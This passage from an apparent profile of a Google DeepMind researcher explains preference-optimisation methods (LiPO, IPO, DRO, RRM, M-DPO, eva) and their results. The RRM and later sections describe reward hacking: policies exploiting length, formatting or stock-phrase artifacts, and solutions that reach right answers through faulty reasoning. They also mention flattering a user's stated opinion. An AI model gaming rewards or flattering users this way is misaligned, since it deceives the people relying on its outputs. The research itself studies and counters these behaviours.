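
The difference on TL;DR was larger in human evaluation than with AutoSxS. Human raters compared three summaries of each post and chose LiPO-λ's as the best 40 per cent of the time, DPO's 19 per cent and PRO's 16 per cent, with no preference in the remaining cases. On AnthropicHH, where the gain had been clearer in the automatic evaluation, they chose LiPO-λ's responses 27 per cent of the time and DPO's and PRO's 20 per cent each.

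With the stronger T5-XXL policy, LiPO-λ's lead over DPO on AnthropicHH fell from 3.1 points to 1.0 (69.81 against 68.81). On TL;DR the lead was 1.4 points, and the intervals overlapped on both datasets. Human raters on TL;DR chose LiPO-λ 27 per cent of the time and DPO 25 per cent. A final experiment used OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people had ranked three responses to each prompt. LiPO-λ won by 27.10 to 25.48 per cent, but the test set had only 155 prompts, so the gap amounts to two or three of them. LiPO-λ's lead in all these comparisons is some evidence for a real effect, but probably a small one for larger models.

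### Limits and later work

LiPO is an offline method, so its lists of responses are completed before training and do not change as the policy improves. Liu and Qin's team suggested drawing new lists from the policy during training. They also noted that the labelling work grows with the square of the list size, because the reward model compares responses in pairs. Eight responses need 28 comparisons and sixteen need 120. Estimating the labels from only some of the comparisons might reduce this work.

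Liu was already working on online training with researchers at Google DeepMind. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, started from Identity Policy Optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one:

(h − 1/(2τ))²

where h is the gap between the log-ratios log(π/π_ref) of the preferred and the rejected response, and τ plays the part of β. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. IPO's has a target, which is 5 if τ = 0.1, and penalises the policy for overshooting it.

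Calandriello and colleagues then drew both responses from the current policy and had a preference model label them. They proved that the loss on these pairs gives the same average update as a game-theoretic method that had looked unrelated. In that method, the policy plays against a copy of itself, and each player tries to produce the preferred response without moving far from the SFT policy. Minimising this loss leads to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing policy alone. A variant, IPO-MD, samples responses from a mixture of the current policy and the SFT policy.

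Two months later Liu was a co-author of a method that needs neither lists nor pairs. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, wanted to learn from single responses with a rating, such as a user's thumbs-up, because such data are far more plentiful than comparisons. Their loss, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), is

½ (r(x, y) − V(x) − τ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))²

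V(x) is a baseline for the prompt, equal to τ times the logarithm of the normalising sum Z(x). Z(x) cancels in DPO but not when each prompt has only one response, so a second network has to learn V(x). With T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, the method significantly outperformed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an earlier method for single responses, on the general preference dataset UltraFeedback.

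The baseline may also explain why the pointwise losses did so badly in the LiPO experiments. Squared error pushes each score toward its label, and the labels are all positive, so every response would have to become more probable than under the SFT policy. That is impossible on average for responses drawn from the SFT policy, because probabilities must add to one. Pairwise losses avoid the problem because the baseline cancels.

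A listwise method published in July 2026 allows for rankings that are unreliable because raters disagree, responses are nearly tied or the reward model errs. It adds a penalty to the ListMLE loss for the worst ranking the policy could face. A list of eight responses has 40,320 possible orders, but the worst is the reverse of the policy's current ranking, so it can be found with a single sort. In experiments, the penalty improved results with noisy labels and largely preserved them with clean ones. LiPO-λ partly addresses this problem by giving little weight to near-ties, but it treats the labels as correct.

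### From Google Research to Google DeepMind

Liu moved from Google Research to Google DeepMind during this work. The RSO paper (September 2023) and the first version of LiPO (February 2024) list Liu's affiliation as Google Research, and the third version of LiPO (January 2025) lists it as Google DeepMind.

Papers from the intervening months narrow down when Liu moved. The most useful is the DRO paper by Richemond and colleagues (May 2024), because its title page separates authors at Google Research from those at Google DeepMind and lists Liu under DeepMind. The online-preference paper of March 2024 also gives DeepMind, but it assigns that affiliation to all thirteen authors, so it is weaker evidence about any one of them. The later title pages of *LAMPO* and *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, July 2024) don't help because they list only "Google".

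In Google's *Building for our AI future*, chief executive Sundar Pichai announced that teams building AI models in Google Research would move into Google DeepMind. SiliconANGLE's *Google announces huge company shakeup* (2024) dates the announcement to April 18. Qin made the same move at some point, according to Google Research's undated staff page, *Zhen Qin*.

The transfer could plausibly explain Liu's new affiliation, but the March paper came out a month earlier. Either Liu had already moved, or the paper listed one affiliation for everyone. The title pages therefore date the change to between February and May 2024, but they don't show that the April reorganisation caused it.

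## Reward hacking, multi-turn training and current role, 2024 to 2026

RSO and LiPO both rely on a reward model to label their training data, so a policy can learn that model's mistakes. In *RRM* (September 2024), Liu, Xiong and colleagues proposed a way to train a "robust reward model" that is less vulnerable to reward hacking. Liu was first and corresponding author, and the paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

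### Artifacts in preference data

Both responses in a preference pair are normally on topic, so a reward model can often predict the label without using the prompt. If 80 per cent of the preferred responses in a dataset are longer, a model that only counts words will be right 80 per cent of the time. Bold type, bullet points, emoji and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:" offer similar shortcuts. Liu and colleagues call these features artifacts. An earlier method, ODIN, splits the reward into a part for quality and a part for length, but this approach works only for artifacts that developers have identified and can measure.

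RRM starts from a causal graph with these variables:

- X is the prompt, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the responses.
- S, the contextual signal, is how much better one response serves the prompt. It depends on X, Y₁ and Y₂.
- A stands for the artifacts, which depend only on Y₁ and Y₂.
- C is the preference label.

S should affect C and A should not, but ordinary preference data can't always show which of them a model has learned. Suppose that better responses are also longer, so consistently that A = S. A model that sets the log-odds of the label to 2S ignores length, and one that sets them to 2A ignores the prompt, but both make the same predictions on these pairs, so adding more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them.

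### Adding responses to other prompts

Liu and colleagues break the link between S and A with responses to other prompts. They shuffle the dataset twice, which matches each example with two others and gives six responses in all. For the first example's prompt, these form 15 pairs, the original and 14 new ones. Three rules set the labels:

- If both responses belong to the prompt, the original label stands.
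- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither does, the pair is a tie, with a target probability of 0.5.

Suppose that one prompt asks how to boil an egg and the other two ask for the capital of Australia and a French translation. In each example the preferred response uses bold type and the rejected one is plain. The 15 pairs for the egg prompt are:

| Pair | Number | Label | Result for bold type |
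|---|---|---|---|
| Bold egg response, plain egg response | 1 | Bold wins | Win |
| Bold egg response, plain response to another prompt | 2 | Egg response wins | Win |
| Plain egg response, bold response to another prompt | 2 | Egg response wins | Loss |
| Egg response, response to another prompt in the same style | 4 | Egg response wins | No difference in style |
| Bold and plain responses, both to other prompts | 4 | Tie | Tie |
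| Two responses to other prompts in the same style | 2 | Tie | No difference in style |

In the original data, the bold response always wins. In the nine pairs where only one response is bold, it wins three, loses two and ties four, a success rate of 56 per cent if a tie counts as half. A model has to use the prompt to achieve a low loss on the new pairs.

Liu and colleagues conclude that training on this data removes the causal link from artifacts to the label, but this is too strong because the original pairs keep their labels. A model could learn to check whether both responses are on topic and still choose the one in bold when they are. The augmentation makes the shortcut less useful but doesn't rule it out, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

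### Results and limits of RRM

The base model was Gemma-2-9b-it, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model on about 700,000 public preference pairs, and the preferred response was longer in about 60 per cent of them. Most of the new pairs were too easy to be useful, so the team ran the ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This brought the training set to 2.4 million examples, which implies that the predictions were off by that much on about a third of the new pairs tested.

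On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, RRM averaged 84.15 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.61 for the ordinary model. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.54 per cent, hardly better than guessing, to 65.57. Accuracy rose from 78.54 to 83.90 per cent on safety but fell from 94.58 to 90.62 on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer.

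They then used the reward models to choose the best of several responses and to label training pairs for DPO. The table gives percentage win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled rate adjusts for differences in response length.

| Policy | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Ordinary | 36.87 | 50.14 | 3,072 |
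| Best of 8 | RRM | 47.68 | 53.19 | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 40.52 | 57.62 | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 62.82 | 63.03 | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.46 | 41.07 | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN | 48.29 | 37.13 | 1,559 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.49 | 43.31 | 1,723 |

With DPO, RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points but the raw rate by only 2.2, which means much of the improvement came from shorter responses of similar quality. The best-of-N results are stronger evidence that RRM reduces reward hacking. Choosing from 64 responses instead of 8 gives a reward model more chances to pick one that exploits its flaws. This increase raised the length-controlled rate by 3.7 points with the ordinary model and 15.1 with RRM.

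On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, the DPO policy trained with RRM scored 8.31, well above the ordinary model's 7.27 but slightly below ODIN's 8.39. A version of RRM without the tied pairs scored 8.44, and its length-controlled win rate was less than a point below the full version's, so the ties seem to contribute little. Language models judged all these responses, and the paper reports no human evaluation.

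Liu and colleagues also tested artifacts other than length. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data and retrained both reward models. They then added the same phrase at random to new responses. The ordinary model selected responses with the phrase more often than RRM did, and an experiment with emoji had the same result. Developers would not have to identify an artifact in advance for the method to work against it.

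RRM assumes that preferences should depend only on how well a response fits the prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that safety is an exception, since their rules can rank an unsafe response above an off-topic one or declare a tie between a safe response and an unsafe one. They propose filtering the new pairs with a safety model or with AI feedback based on written principles. The method also does not address shortcuts that depend on the prompt. For example, flattering an opinion that the user has just expressed is on topic, so the augmentation does not discourage it.

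### Robust reward models by 2026

Later work supported RRM's approach but showed that reward hacking remained a problem. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) found the augmentation effective, and noted that averaging several reward models, a common alternative, can slow reward hacking but not prevent it. Its method searches for responses that the reward model scores incorrectly and adds them to the training data. This targets the model's weaknesses, whereas RRM relies on random responses from the dataset.

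*HARVE* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and one that exploits a known weakness, covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. It tested eight reward models on the benchmark and found severe failures on particular patterns. It also proposed a repair that needs no retraining. Many reward models score a response by multiplying a list of numbers that represents it, h, by a fixed list of weights, w. HARVE uses a small set of examples to find the directions in h that correspond to hacking, and removes the part of w that lies along them.

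With weights w = (3, 4), for instance, a response with h = (5, 1) scores 19 and one with h = (1, 2) scores 11. If the first coordinate represents hacking, the edited weights are (0, 4), and the scores become 4 and 8, so the second response now ranks higher. The repair takes much less computation than RRM's additional training, but it needs examples of the patterns to remove.

A third approach is based on the premise that any reward model will eventually fail. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), training stops when the policy begins to over-optimise the reward model. An expert then comments on new responses, the researchers update the reward model, and training resumes. In one experiment, the researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research, with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert.

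### Multi-turn training for mathematics

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, which avoids much of the difficulty with learned rewards. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) applied preference optimization to models that solve problems with the help of Python. In each of up to six rounds, the model writes reasoning and code, and an interpreter runs the code and returns the output. Wei Xiong, then an intern at Google DeepMind, was first author, and Liu was last author and one of three corresponding authors.

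DPO was designed for a single response that the policy writes in its entirety. If developers apply it to a whole transcript, it treats the interpreter's output as the policy's own text. If a rejected solution contains faulty code followed by a long error message, for example, the loss pushes down the probability of every word in the message, even though that probability has no effect on what Python prints. Xiong and colleagues found that learning to predict such output generally hurts reasoning.

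Their multi-turn version, M-DPO, masks the user's question and the interpreter's output, so that only the model's own turns count:

−log σ( β Σₕ log(π(aₕ⁺|sₕ⁺)/π_ref(aₕ⁺|sₕ⁺)) − β Σₕ log(π(aₕ⁻|sₕ⁻)/π_ref(aₕ⁻|sₕ⁻)) )

Here aₕ is what the model writes in turn h, and sₕ is everything before it. The plus and minus signs mark the correct and the incorrect solution. The interpreter's output is part of sₕ, so the model reads it but does not learn to predict it.

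The full derivation contains one more term, which measures how much better or worse than expected the model's prospects are after each tool output. The term is zero when the same code always produces the same output. A person's replies are unpredictable, so in a conversation the term is not zero and M-DPO would be biased. Xiong and colleagues suggest learning a value network for such cases, much as DRO does.

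For each problem, they sampled 30 solutions, sorted them by whether the final answer was correct, and took one from each group to form a preference pair. They repeated the process three times with new problems. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH, a harder set.

| Base model | Test | SFT | DPO without masking | M-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
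| Gemma 1.1 7B | GSM8K | 77.5 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | MATH | 46.1 | 48.9 | 51.2 |
| CodeGemma 1.1 7B | GSM8K | 77.3 | 79.1 | 81.5 |
| CodeGemma 1.1 7B | MATH | 46.4 | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 77.8 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH | 42.7 | 45.1 | 47.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 84.1 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MATH | 51.0 | 53.1 | 54.5 |

M-DPO had the highest score in every row, and masking accounted for about a third to just over half of its gain over SFT. The team also replaced the reference policy π_ref with the latest policy after each round, which let the model move steadily away from the SFT policy. This choice mattered at least as much as masking. When they kept the SFT policy as the reference throughout, Gemma 1.1 reached only 79.9 per cent on GSM8K and 48.0 on MATH, less than DPO without masking. They suspect that the extra freedom helps because checking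 the answer gives a more accurate reward than those used for chat.

A model can pass the check by memorising an answer and giving it after faulty reasoning. The team removed solutions that gave the right answer despite an error in their last piece of code, but the method does not distinguish between good and poor solutions that reach the right answer. M-DPO training also seems to have taught the models little new mathematics. With more than 16 attempts at each problem, the SFT and M-DPO models solved about the same share, so M-DPO mainly made a correct first attempt more likely.

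### Self-play and other joint work

Training usually draws on a fixed set of prompts, which becomes less useful as the policy masters it. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), with Liu as third author, introduced eva, a game in which a creator writes prompts and a solver answers them. The creator looks for prompts where the solver's responses differ widely in reward, and writes variations on them. If three responses earn 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the solver can do well but not reliably, so it has something to learn. If all three earn 0.9, or all earn 0.1, the prompt is probably too easy or too hard. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries, eva raised the win rate of Gemma-2-9b-it from 51.6 to 60.1 per cent with DPO and from 52.6 to 62.4 per cent with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method. In a comparison of self-play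 methods, *PopuLoRA* (2026) notes that eva's reward comes from a learned preference model rather than a program that checks answers. A prompt may therefore look informative only because the reward model misjudges some responses.

Liu also co-authored four 2024 papers on sources of feedback. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled two responses from the current policy at each training step and asked a language model to choose the better one. Human raters preferred the results to those of both offline preference optimization and RLHF, and developers could change what the policy learned by rewriting the judging model's instructions. Calandriello and colleagues supplied theory for this kind of online training.

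Richemond and colleagues used ratings of single responses, partly because people find comparisons harder as models improve and both responses are good. In RMBoost, Shen and colleagues reversed the usual order by deciding whether the second response should be better or worse than the first before it was written. A language model then wrote it to fit, with instructions about qualities such as helpfulness and relevance. This reduces labelling errors, but the second response is less like what a model would normally write.

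According to dblp, Liu's co-authors Rishabh Joshi and Bilal Piot each worked on five of the seven 2024 papers described above, and Jiaming Shen, Zhen Qin and Daniele Calandriello each worked on three. Joshi had already worked with Liu on SLiC-HF, RSO and LiPO. Xiong worked on both RRM and the mathematics paper.

### Gemini and current role

Liu's Hugging Face profile, which is listed under the Google organisation, includes the first technical report on Gemini, Google's main family of language models, among Liu's papers. This suggests that Liu contributed to Gemini, but the profile does not describe the contribution. The RRM, M-DPO and eva papers report experiments that involved training open models such as Gemma, but do not indicate whether Google used the methods in Gemini.

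The latest dated evidence of Liu's work is a July 2025 paper on distilling Pairwise Ranking Prompting, listed on CSAuthors, which gives Liu's affiliation as Google DeepMind. The site also lists four conference papers from 2025: RRM, LiPO, the mathematics paper and *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, which is probably the self-play paper under a new title. Liu's Google Research staff page was still online in August 2026, but it is undated and gives no job title. There is no sign of a new employer in 2026, though this does not confirm that Liu is still at Google DeepMind.

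These profiles and bibliographies list only papers, not talks, interviews or posts by Liu on AI safety or governance. The closest thing to a public statement is the ethics section of RRM, in which Liu and 17 co-authors describe their aim as "contributing to the development of more reliable AI systems". The section takes no position on AI policy or the wider risks of AI.
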